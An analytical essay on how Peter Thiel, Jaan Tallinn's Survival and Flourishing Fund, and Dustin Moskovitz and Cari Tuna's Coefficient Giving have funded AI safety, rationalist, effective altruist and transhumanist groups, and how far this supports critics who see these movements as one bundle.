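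In 2017 Anders asked Thiel for money for Paradigm Academy, a company related to Leverage, and promised to find or train ten "masters" of various disciplines within three years. By 2019 Leverage's original project had collapsed, and some former members later described lasting psychological harm.

The Thiel Foundation nevertheless supported the smaller institute that remained. In its history and FAQ, Leverage Research (2023) reported that the foundation was giving it $135,000 a year, a little under a third of its projected budget. Leverage had by then limited donations from organizations to $50,000 a year, with an exception only for the Thiel Foundation. The institute now studied how scientific discoveries happen, starting with the history of electricity, and in 2021 it had invited Thiel to speak at a workshop on obstacles to scientific progress. Leverage's early researchers had considered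 working on AGI and rejected it as too risky, but that is different from campaigning to stop others from building it, and it evidently did not put Thiel off.

In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris treats the shared backing of Leverage and the rationalists as evidence of a common purpose. He argues that Thiel, Tallinn and other billionaires paid for intellectual dead ends in order "to defang serious critical inquiry" among clever young people. He also objects that Laurenson accepted a $35,000 grant for her article from SFF, whose main funder, Tallinn, had also funded Leverage. This is a real conflict of interest, though Laurenson discloses the grant, and it is a reason to be careful with her more sympathetic judgments of Leverage. It gives little reason to doubt her report of Thiel's donations, since Leverage itself confirms that his foundation was a donor. Morris's claim about motive has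 much weaker support. He infers what the donors wanted from what he thinks their money achieved, and the reasons Thiel has given for his donations over many years suggest a different motive.

### The break with AI safety

New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of a January 2023 speech at the Oxford Union in which Thiel explained his disillusionment. He recalled that in about 2003 people still told a hopeful story about AI, and that the Singularity Institute had wanted to speed up progress while being "a little bit careful". When he reconnected with people there by 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward as hard, and the group had become something like an "escapist Burning Man camp". He said it had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". Thiel felt that Yudkowsky's gloomy April 2022 essay, "Death with Dignity",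 confirmed his suspicion.

The date of 2015 agrees with MIRI's donor list, which suggests that the foundation's support had almost ended by then. Thiel's description of the institute he originally funded is less accurate. Safety was already its central concern when he arrived, and it sought money for safe systems in the 2007 campaign. The institute later became more pessimistic, but Thiel seems to have heard mainly the exciting part of its early message, as Karnofsky had suspected in 2012.

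Thiel's tone was milder on Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024. He called the frightening account of AI "way more compelling" and thought effective altruists were "winning the arguments" this time. He expected their fears to lead to regulation. He suggested that nuclear power had stalled because people came to see it as apocalyptic, since a country with power stations was close to being able to make weapons. He has said elsewhere that apocalyptic fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously, though he thinks a society with no growth would be even more dangerous.

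In September 2025, Thiel began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, comes before the end of the world. *The Washington Post* obtained recordings. In the first lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in an earlier century, but in the twenty-first is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He was describing a type of person and did not say that either of them was the Antichrist. In an interview, he said that the Antichrist would probably appear as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even "as an effective altruist".

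Thiel's theological argument rests on his older one about stagnation, with a political danger added. He argues that without growth, people fight over a fixed stock of goods, and AI is the only field in which he still sees much progress. In his account, frightened people will hand power to any authority that promises them "peace and safety", and an authority strong enough to halt a technology everywhere would be a worldwide tyranny. By this reasoning, anyone who campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, as MIRI now does, is preparing the way for that tyranny, whatever their intentions.

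Thiel has kept developing the idea. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and published two essays in the religious journal *First Things*, the second by July. In the second essay, Thiel and his co-author, Sam Wolfe, picture the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses the risks of AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. According to Lichtenberg, AI safety researchers are "legionnaires" in this scheme, who serve a future tyrant without knowing it. Thiel has reportedly extended the criticism to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

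Lichtenberg also points out how well the theory suits Thiel's business interests. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that benefits from light regulation, and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. But he had argued since about 2008 that slow technological progress was dangerous, and had donated money on that basis. His investments may make the conclusion more comfortable for him, but his earlier views can explain it without them.

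### Gifts outside these movements

Much of the foundation's giving had nothing to do with AI or transhumanism. It supported the Committee to Protect Journalists, which defends reporters against reprisals, and the Human Rights Foundation, which organizes the Oslo Freedom Forum. According to Inside Philanthropy, it also gave at least $400,000 to the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes Rand's individualist philosophy, and supported the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank. These gifts fit Thiel's libertarian and conservative politics. Seasteading does too, so it is doubtful that the Seasteading Institute's place among the futurist groups of 2010 reflects a shared ideology of AI.

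The Thiel Foundation also funds work on the ideas of René Girard, a French thinker at Stanford who captivated Thiel when Thiel was a student. Girard held that people mostly want things because others want them, so that imitation leads to rivalry and rivalry to violence. The foundation's Imitatio programme develops and spreads this theory, and the foundation has supported other groups that study it, such as the Colloquium on Violence and Religion. Inside Philanthropy finds that the foundation has now narrowed its work to two main programmes, the fellowship and Imitatio. Girard's view of rivalry is also the basis of Thiel's fear that people will turn on one another if the economy stops growing. Girard's theory is not part of the TESCREAL bundle, but it has probably influenced Thiel's recent thinking more than anything else he has funded.

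### A donor who turned against a recipient

The single-project view fits much of Thiel's futurist giving between 2005 and about 2013. He supported life extension, transhumanism and the study of superhuman AI, helped create a meeting place for all of them, and introduced them to other donors. His complaint that the institute moved away from transhumanism implies that he had thought of it as a transhumanist cause.

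Even then, however, Thiel hoped for rapid progress, while Yudkowsky had already concluded that rapid progress without safety could be fatal. Their shared interest in superhuman AI was enough to support a decade of gifts, and the disagreement did not show in the gifts. Thiel was already citing technological progress as his reason in 2010, long before the quarrel became public, so he did not invent that reason later to excuse a change of mind.

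Thiel today expects much less from AI than MIRI does. He has compared its importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s and doubts that it will be enough to end stagnation, while MIRI expects superintelligence to transform or destroy the world. Critics could answer, following Torres, that both sides belong to one movement whose members picture much the same future. That may be true of some of AGI's enthusiasts and opponents, but it describes Thiel poorly. If he came to share MIRI's expectation, his case against a halt would be much weaker, because extinction would be worse than stagnation.

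Thiel's early money mattered whatever his reasons were. It helped MIRI survive and brought its ideas to a larger audience, and Gebru and Torres's case for the bundle does not depend on donors continuing to give. But claims about the present need to account for the break between Thiel and MIRI. Morris wrote in 2026 that Yudkowsky lives in a "Thiel-funded bubble", more than a decade after the Thiel Foundation had all but stopped giving to MIRI. MIRI moved away from its early patron's enthusiasm for faster technology and found other funders, which suggests that rich donors do not reliably steer the groups they fund.

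## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Thiel and Tallinn both supported Yudkowsky's institute when it had few rich backers, but only Tallinn has kept funding people who worry about AI. He came across the subject on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky wrote before launching LessWrong, and was persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. If people built a machine that was better than them at all such work, it could design a still better machine, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

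In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others start the Future of Life Institute, which funds research and campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. *TIME* magazine highlighted his role in founding and funding both organizations when it named him to its 2026 philanthropy list, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Tallinn's reputation helped as well as his money. Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times, but began to take them seriously only when Tallinn, who was known for practical work in software, did.

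Tallinn says his priority is reducing the risk that advanced technology, especially AI, will destroy humanity. Most of his money has gone to groups in the United States. When a reader asked why a European gave so much there, Tallinn replied in a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) that it was because of the options available and partly because of history. When he became interested in AI safety, he said, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, so he found his collaborators in the Bay Area. This supports the pragmatic view's claim that a small field left donors with few choices. It also explains how Tallinn, a Skype engineer from Estonia, came to depend on the advice of one close-knit community.

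### The 2020–2024 pledge

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) publicly committed to donating a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency, so a lasting rise in the price would increase it but a brief spike would not.

In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, which made the commitment $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports $22 million in grants. By 2024 the lowest price had risen to $2,100, which made the commitment $42 million (20,000 × $2,100). Tallinn gave $51 million that year in what he calls "endpoint grants", apparently meaning money that reaches the organizations doing the work. He spent another $2 million on administration and software for his philanthropy.

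The pledge ended there, but Tallinn continued to give. He promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round and gave more than three times that. When someone asked whether he had a plan to give the rest away before advanced AI arrived, he said he did not. He was unsure when it would arrive, and even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

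### How SFF allocates the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, co-founded that charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped devise its method. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund" because it mostly organizes applications and advice while donors pay for the grants. Besides Tallinn, Jed McCaleb, the Future of Life Institute and others have funded parts of some rounds.

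SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works roughly as follows:

1. An applicant first needs a speculation grant, a quick advance on any later award. The people who approve these advances are chosen by Tallinn or by one of SFF's advisers.
2. Each assessor states how much a further dollar to each applicant would be worth. The value usually falls as the applicant receives more.
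3. The assessors discuss the applications and revise their figures.
4. Tallinn states how much he values letting each assessor direct a further dollar.
5. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money among the assessors and works out an amount for each applicant.
6. Tallinn can adjust the results, and he remains free to make grants that the process did not recommend.

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, are considering three organizations, and Tallinn has $200,000 to give. The table shows invented values for each $100,000 block.

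| Judgment | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana on organization X | 10 | 4 |
| Ana on organization Y | 6 | 3 |
| Ana on organization Z | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on organization X | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on organization Y | 6 | 3 |
| Ben on organization Z | 9 | 4 |
| Tallinn on Ana's choices | 10 | 5 |
| Tallinn on Ben's choices | 8 | 4 |

Tallinn values Ana's first choice at 10 and Ben's at 8, so Ana directs the first $100,000 to X. Tallinn values Ana's next choice at only 5, so Ben directs the second $100,000 to Z. Y gets nothing, even though its average score of 6 is higher than X's 5 or Z's 4.5. If Tallinn added another $100,000, Ana would direct it to Y, because she thinks the first $100,000 for Y is worth more than a second for X. The real software uses smooth curves and many more assessors, but the principle is similar.

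SFF intends this result. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". In that round, SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, although at least two of the twelve assessors publicly opposed it.

A grant on SFF's list is weaker evidence of Tallinn's beliefs than one he made after studying the recipient himself, although he still decides how much each assessor's opinion counts and accepts or changes the result.

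SFF also has an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The committee's 28 listed grants in 2024 total $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, for work on safe AI.

### The three tracks of 2025

In 2024 SFF began dividing its assessors into three tracks, which it kept in 2025. The Main Track had a general brief. Assessors in the Freedom Track looked for ways to stop AI from concentrating power in governments or companies, and those in the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI "to empower the disempowered". All assessors could consider any eligible application, whichever track the applicant had chosen.

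| Track | Assessors | Planned budget | Amount recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average of all assessors | None | None | $3.58 million |

The round totaled $34.3 million, well above the expected $10–20 million. The three Freedom assessors directed almost as much as the six on the Main Track, but little of this went to projects aimed specifically at freedom. Applications that chose only the Freedom Track received $1.11 million from all assessors combined, while the Freedom assessors directed more than $1.5 million to MIRI alone.

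The Fairness assessors, who included Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, directed about 5 percent of the total. They alone recommended the grants of $170,000 to Angelina Wang's responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University and $195,000 to the AI & Democracy Foundation, so neither group would have received anything from the other assessors.

Many of the assessors came from the movements that SFF funds. Two of the six on the Main Track in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Their track recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million, and the Freedom Track supplied the rest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, among the 2024 assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, another rationalist writer, was a Freedom Track assessor in both years,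 and the Initiative Committee gave him an unconditional $200,000 in 2024.

This is close to the mechanism that the single-project view describes, in which the people a donor supports go on to advise the donor. SFF also shares its assessors' advice with other donors. After the 2025 round, it published a second list, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which showed where the assessors thought additional money should go. However, SFF publishes most assessors' names, rotates them and reports how much each track gave to each recipient. Few private donors disclose as much about who advises them.

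The matching offer behind MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was part of a scheme Tallinn introduced that year. Applicants could choose to take some of their money as matching funds, and the software favoured those who did. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for instance, chose to receive 25 cents for each dollar it raised elsewhere, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000. Tallinn said he wanted to help groups raise money more widely because SFF's funds had become "ridiculously contested".

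### The recipients by movement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its recommendations from 2019 to 2026 in one table. Most are labeled only "general support", so classifying them means looking at each organization's main work. The examples below include matching pledges and, for 2026, Moskovitz's money as well as Tallinn's.

| Movement | Examples, with year and amount |
|---|---|
| AI safety | The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, now METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities (2023, $3,247,000); PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development (2026, $1,497,000) |
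| Rationalist community | Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills (2021, $1,207,000); LessWrong (2021, $1,055,000) |
| Effective altruism | EA Infrastructure Fund (2021, $699,000); 80,000 Hours (2019, $280,000) |
| Longtermism | Long-Term Future Fund (2021, $1,417,000); Center on Long-Term Risk (2023, $1,327,000) |
| Transhumanism | Foresight Institute (2026, $1,113,000); European Biostasis Foundation, which preserves bodies at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them (2021, $103,000) |
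| None of these | Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service (2024, $1,000,000); Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank (2025, $777,000); European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends civil liberties (2026, $142,000) |

Tallinn is therefore a shared funder by any reasonable definition, with gifts to all five movements, but the amounts are very uneven. In the main round of 2026, about three-quarters of the money went to AI safety groups. Longtermist groups, including those working on pandemics and food shortages, received about 8 percent, rationalist groups 6 percent, transhumanist groups 5 percent and mainstream effective altruist groups little more than 1 percent. Groups clearly outside the movements also received about 5 percent. A few organizations could be classified differently, but AI safety would still be far ahead.

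The groups outside the movements have little in common politically. The conservative Institute for Family Studies appears in the same round as the European civil-liberties centre. In 2024 Tallinn gave $75,000 to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing that published some of Gebru's best-known criticism of AI. He had supported work on present-day harms before SFF existed. He gave the London company Faculty AI 350 ether in 2018 and 50 bitcoins in 2020, worth about $750,000 in total at the time. Fortune (2020) reported that the money would fund work on problems such as algorithmic bias and data privacy. He had earlier invested in the company.

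Tallinn's lists also include some of Thiel's interests. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws, received $950,000 over six rounds between 2019 and 2024. The lists also include $250,000 in 2026 for Pronomos Capital Management to promote self-governing jurisdictions. Patri Friedman, who founded Pronomos, had earlier set up the Seasteading Institute with Thiel.

### Life extension and human enhancement

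Tallinn gave less to life-extension groups than to new cities. His listed amounts for them total $686,000 over seven years, including $189,000 conditional on matching gifts. The largest unconditional sum was $220,000 in 2025 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which treats ageing and death as humanity's central problem. The Freedom Track recommended $213,000 of that and the Main Track $7,000, so the grant seems to reflect the enthusiasm of one or more of the three Freedom assessors more than any general policy.

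The Foresight Institute, one of the groups Thiel promoted in 2010, is a larger but less certain case. It received $80,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2022, $51,000 in 2024 and $175,000 in 2025. In 2026 the amount rose to $769,000, plus a matching pledge of $293,000. The institute also received $485,000 in 2021, but only as the host of a separate project, the AI Objectives Institute.

The Foresight Institute still works on nanotechnology and longevity but has added secure AI to its programme. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers researchers grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. Tallinn's grants were for general support, so outsiders cannot tell how much paid for AI safety and how much for transhumanist research. This lets critics count all of the money as transhumanist funding and defenders count most of it as AI safety funding.

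Tallinn's support for human enhancement is now more explicit. In 2026 SFF announced a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an estimated $2–4 million of his money. In the announcement, SFF argues that AI could replace the human species and that enhancing people, especially their intelligence, would offer "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". It planned to announce the recipients by the end of November.

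The enhancement round is some of the best evidence in Tallinn's record for the single-project view, because SFF presents a classic transhumanist aim as a response to the danger that AI safety groups worry about. Earlier grants also support this view. In 2022 SFF recommended $482,000 for Pronatalist.org, which encourages people to have more children, and in 2023 it recommended $700,000 for a Harvard team studying the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Gebru and Torres, who trace these movements to eugenics, would probably see such grants as part of that inheritance. But SFF's list doesn't include reasons for the grants, and neither recipient is mainly concerned with AI. Enhancement was also one of three new causes for which SFF announced rounds of equal size in 2026, along with climate change and animal welfare.

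### The 2026 round with Moskovitz

In the 2026 main round, Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, separately from his main giving through Good Ventures. SFF expected to distribute $63.6 million, more than twice the upper end of its original estimate. Tallinn's listed amounts come to $25.1 million, or $34.1 million with matching pledges, and Moskovitz's come to $29.0 million.

Tallinn funded all 115 entries on the list, and Moskovitz also funded 70 of them. The 45 that Tallinn funded alone include METR, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Moskovitz may have left some of these to Coefficient Giving, which had previously funded the Center for AI Safety, but SFF does not give his reasons.

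The two donors were willing to fund many of the same organizations, though overlap was likely because they chose from one pool of applicants. They differed much more in how much they gave. In 25 of the 70 shared entries, one man gave at least five times as much as the other, even after matching pledges. The next table compares some of the larger cases and adds what Tallinn gave in 2025, when he was the only funder.

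| Recipient | Tallinn, 2025, with matching | Tallinn, 2026, before matching | Tallinn, 2026, with matching | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | $175,000 | $769,000 | $1,062,000 | $51,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $7,000 | $104,000 | $771,000 |
| Epoch AI | None | $104,000 | $104,000 | $542,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $662,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $178,000 | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |
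| PauseAI Global | None | $1,017,000 | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| LEV Foundation | None | $1,000 | $190,000 | $1,168,000 |

Tallinn's earlier grants suggest that he was interested in both FAR AI, a research group that studies how AI systems fail, and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to keep people from making dangerous viruses. He gave FAR AI $919,000 in 2025, and the two men together gave it almost the same amount, $875,000, in 2026. He gave Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, $600,000 in 2024, and the two men together gave it $646,000 in 2026.

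In these cases Moskovitz seems to have taken over most of the funding that Tallinn used to provide. The S-Process should produce this result if its software counts every donor's money when it values the next dollar. In the invented example above, a second donor who gave X its first $100,000 would cut the value of Tallinn's next gift to X from 10 to 4, and Tallinn's money would go elsewhere. A small gift from one donor beside a large gift from another can therefore mean that the two agree on the organization's value and have divided the cost.

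The difference over the Foresight Institute is harder to explain this way. Tallinn's amount rose about sixfold while Moskovitz added only $51,000, so Tallinn, or the assessors he trusted most, probably valued the institute more highly. The 2026 entry for Cornell, a group called the LIL Lab, is similar, with $433,000 from Tallinn and $27,000 from Moskovitz.

Moskovitz did fund some transhumanist groups, however. He gave $1,168,000 to the LEV Foundation, Aubrey de Grey's latest organization. Thiel had supported de Grey's earlier work on ageing. Moskovitz also gave $740,000 to Less Death, the charity that had hosted the Vitalism project. In one round, he gave life-extension groups nearly three times as much as Tallinn had given them through SFF since 2019. The largest amount he gave, just over $3 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

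Both men also funded PauseAI Global's campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn gave it more than $1 million even though an early stake in Anthropic had made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, he has also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of more than $10 million whose other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

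This combination makes sense for a donor who fears AI, is unsure what will help and backs several approaches at once. It is harder to reconcile with a settled plan to bring about superintelligence. But the joint round supports part of the critics' case. Two of the largest donors in these movements used one process, run by people from the same community, to fund AI safety, LessWrong and life extension together, so their overlapping gifts can no longer be explained as a coincidence between separate decisions.

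## Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz gave through SFF in 2026, but he and Tuna do most of their giving through Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. When it changed its name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Tallinn would need nearly 80 years to give that much at his 2024 rate.

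### From the foundation to the recipient

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). A program officer investigates a possible grant and submits it for internal review. If the reviewers approve, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to Good Ventures, which pays the recipient. Good Ventures funded $575 million in recommended grants in 2023.

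Moskovitz and Tuna can refuse a recommendation, but for years they seem to have rarely done so. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he had "deferred for a really long time". In global health, Coefficient Giving often relies on GiveWell's research, so two sets of advisers may review a grant before Good Ventures pays for it.

Other donors use the advice too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that they had given more than $300 million by the time of the renaming, mostly to global health. That $300 million is less than a tenth of the $4 billion. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the new name reflects this work with many donors.

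### Choosing causes

Coefficient Giving judges a possible cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem gets from others. It matters because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. A disease that kills many people may therefore score badly if governments already spend billions on it. Tractability is how much progress a funder could realistically bring about.

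These standards don't settle how a hen's suffering compares with a child's life, or how much future people should count. Open Philanthropy responded by dividing its money among several moral outlooks, an approach it called worldview diversification. One outlook puts people alive today first, another gives animals substantial weight, and another gives priority to the long-term future. Staff look for the best grants within each.

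To see why a donor might do this, suppose you think there is a 25% chance that hens matter a great deal, in which case a campaign against cages does 100 times as much good as the same money spent on mosquito nets. If hens don't matter, the campaign does no good. The campaign's average value is then 25 times that of the nets (0.25 × 100). If you followed the average, you would spend everything on hens because of a belief you think is probably false. Dividing the budget ensures that some of it goes to children whichever belief is true.

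Open Philanthropy therefore designed its method to avoid relying on a single doctrine, and it must divide its budget between longtermism and outlooks that reject longtermism. Critics could reply that judging causes by these three standards is typical of effective altruism, so even a grant for mosquito nets is based on thinking from within the TESCREAL bundle.

### Gifts to the movements

Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, a copy of one record in the grants database, links to more than 2,600 others. The table lists some of the gifts to rationalist and AI safety organizations, including larger recent ones that recipients or journalists have reported.

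| Recipient | Movement | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student project that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers | AI safety | 2019 | $250,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | Rationalist community | September 2022 | $4,500,000 over two years |
| Alignment Research Center | AI safety | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Rationalist community | 2023 | $2,960,000 over two years |
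| Redwood Research | AI safety | Reported in September 2026 | $36,000,000 |
| Resolution, formerly called Sequent | AI safety | 2026 | $160,000,000, part of it conditional |

MIRI also received about $14.8 million for its own work between 2016 and 2020. The grant to what later became MATS was typical of the early years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says that very few philanthropists then took the risks of rapid AI progress seriously, so Coefficient Giving mostly funded training and young research centres and let them try different approaches. The grant to Resolution is 640 times as large as the one to the future MATS.

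In *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, its record of the 2022 grants, Open Philanthropy presented its support for LessWrong as a way to build up the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, not as support for rationalism. This was also the part of its giving closest to longtermism. Its gifts to effective altruism included a grant for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that served as a conference venue. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, later said he regretted that grant.

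Transhumanism has no comparable place in the couple's main giving. Good Ventures has listed ten major focus areas: AI risk, biosecurity, building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, forecasting, farm animal welfare, global health and development, global public health policy, global aid policy, South Asian air quality and scientific research. None of them is life extension or human enhancement. Scientific research could include the biology of ageing, so the list does not rule out individual grants, but a donor who shared Thiel's early enthusiasm for defeating ageing would probably have given it its own programme. The $1.9 million that Moskovitz gave to two life-extension groups in 2026 went through SFF, on the advice of SFF's assessors.

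### Malaria and AI in 2026

In November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised $3.5 billion to programmes that GiveWell recommends, on top of $1 billion already committed for that year. The total of $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 is roughly what Coefficient Giving had directed to all causes in its first 11 years. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, breaks it down as follows:

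| Purpose | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommendations | 2026 | $1.0 billion |
| GiveWell's core grantmaking | 2027 | $1.5 billion |
| Expanded work on malaria | 2027–2028 | $2.0 billion |

For comparison, GiveWell's grants totaled $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). A 2026 grant of $62.6 million pays for more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets in Nigeria.

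Reid attributes the increase mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give their money away faster. Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors. If so, saving a life will probably cost more later, because donors will already have funded the cheapest opportunities. Charities also need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger sums.

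Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have also grown. Resolution, a research group that works on aligning very powerful AI, announced its award in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* puts the guaranteed part at $108 million. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, warns of "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

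Outsiders cannot work out exactly how the money is divided between causes, because the database is incomplete. Jacco, a forum user who compiled figures on effective altruist funding, revised them after a reader pointed out that as much as half of the 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks might be missing. Jacco's breakdown suggests that Open Philanthropy's funding for AI grew while its funding for other catastrophic risks stayed about level. Kairos, which supports newcomers to AI safety and helps start new organizations, announced on the same forum $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving for two years.

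Still, the $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations is 28 times the grant to Resolution, and it's hard to explain as part of a plan to bring about superintelligence. Counting mosquito nets as effective altruism, and so as part of the bundle, doesn't explain much, because a donor can support them without any view on AGI. The reason to fund nets is that malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024.

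Comparing dollar amounts can also mislead because global health has many large funders, including governments, while AI safety has few. A sum that adds little to the world's health spending can pay for much of a young research field. So Moskovitz and Tuna may have varied motives and still have great power over AI safety and related causes. In 2024, several organizations found out how much they depended on the couple's funding.

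### The 2024 exits

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. It was not closing whole programmes, and the cuts affected less than 10 percent of any one focus area. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes in the near term. Good Ventures had given $575 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023, and 5 percent of that would be about $29 million.

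Good Ventures said the reason was its leaders' limited attention. It had added many causes quickly as it tried to spend faster, and each new one took up their time and energy. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the recipients' work. It acknowledged that it was probably leaving good opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

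Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, so people pieced one together from what recipients had heard. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* ..., a contributor said that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects, and on wild animals. That funding had paid for much of the recent work at Rethink Priorities, a research group. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, had agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but the other projects had no secure funding. The contributor thought Rethink Priorities had probably also lost money for research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally).

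The withdrawal from the rationalist community had begun before the announcement of June 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) divides Lightcone's $2.96 million in 2023 funding into $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, which it was ceasing to support. After the announcement, Lightcone could not get money for LessWrong either.

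### What Moskovitz said about reputation

Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that Moskovitz and Tuna were protecting their reputation. Moskovitz answered at length, complaining that everyone else had treated the matter as "reputation risk", while he cared about where his responsibility lay. He no longer wanted to learn that someone he loathed had been given a public platform and that, in his words, "I paid for the platform".

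He didn't name the person or event in that comment, but he blamed rationalists for making room for such people through their "decoupling norms". Decoupling means judging a claim separately from who makes it and how others might use it. Rationalists see this as a way to think clearly about subjects that make people angry. Moskovitz thought it let objectionable people in, even at other groups' events. He wrote that he could not choose the effective altruists' norms for them, but added, "I can control whether I fuel it".

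An organizer of Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley, guessed that Open Philanthropy saw the conference's choice of speakers as a reputational risk. Another participant thought the problem was that the rationalist community attracted people with racist views, such as believers in "human biodiversity", a name for theories of inborn racial differences.

If that contributor was right, Moskovitz, one of the bundle's largest donors, seems to have withdrawn from part of it over an objection similar to Gebru and Torres's complaint about discriminatory attitudes. Critics could say that he confirmed their description of the rationalists. But he kept funding AI safety and effective altruism, which shows that he did not regard the movements as a single package.

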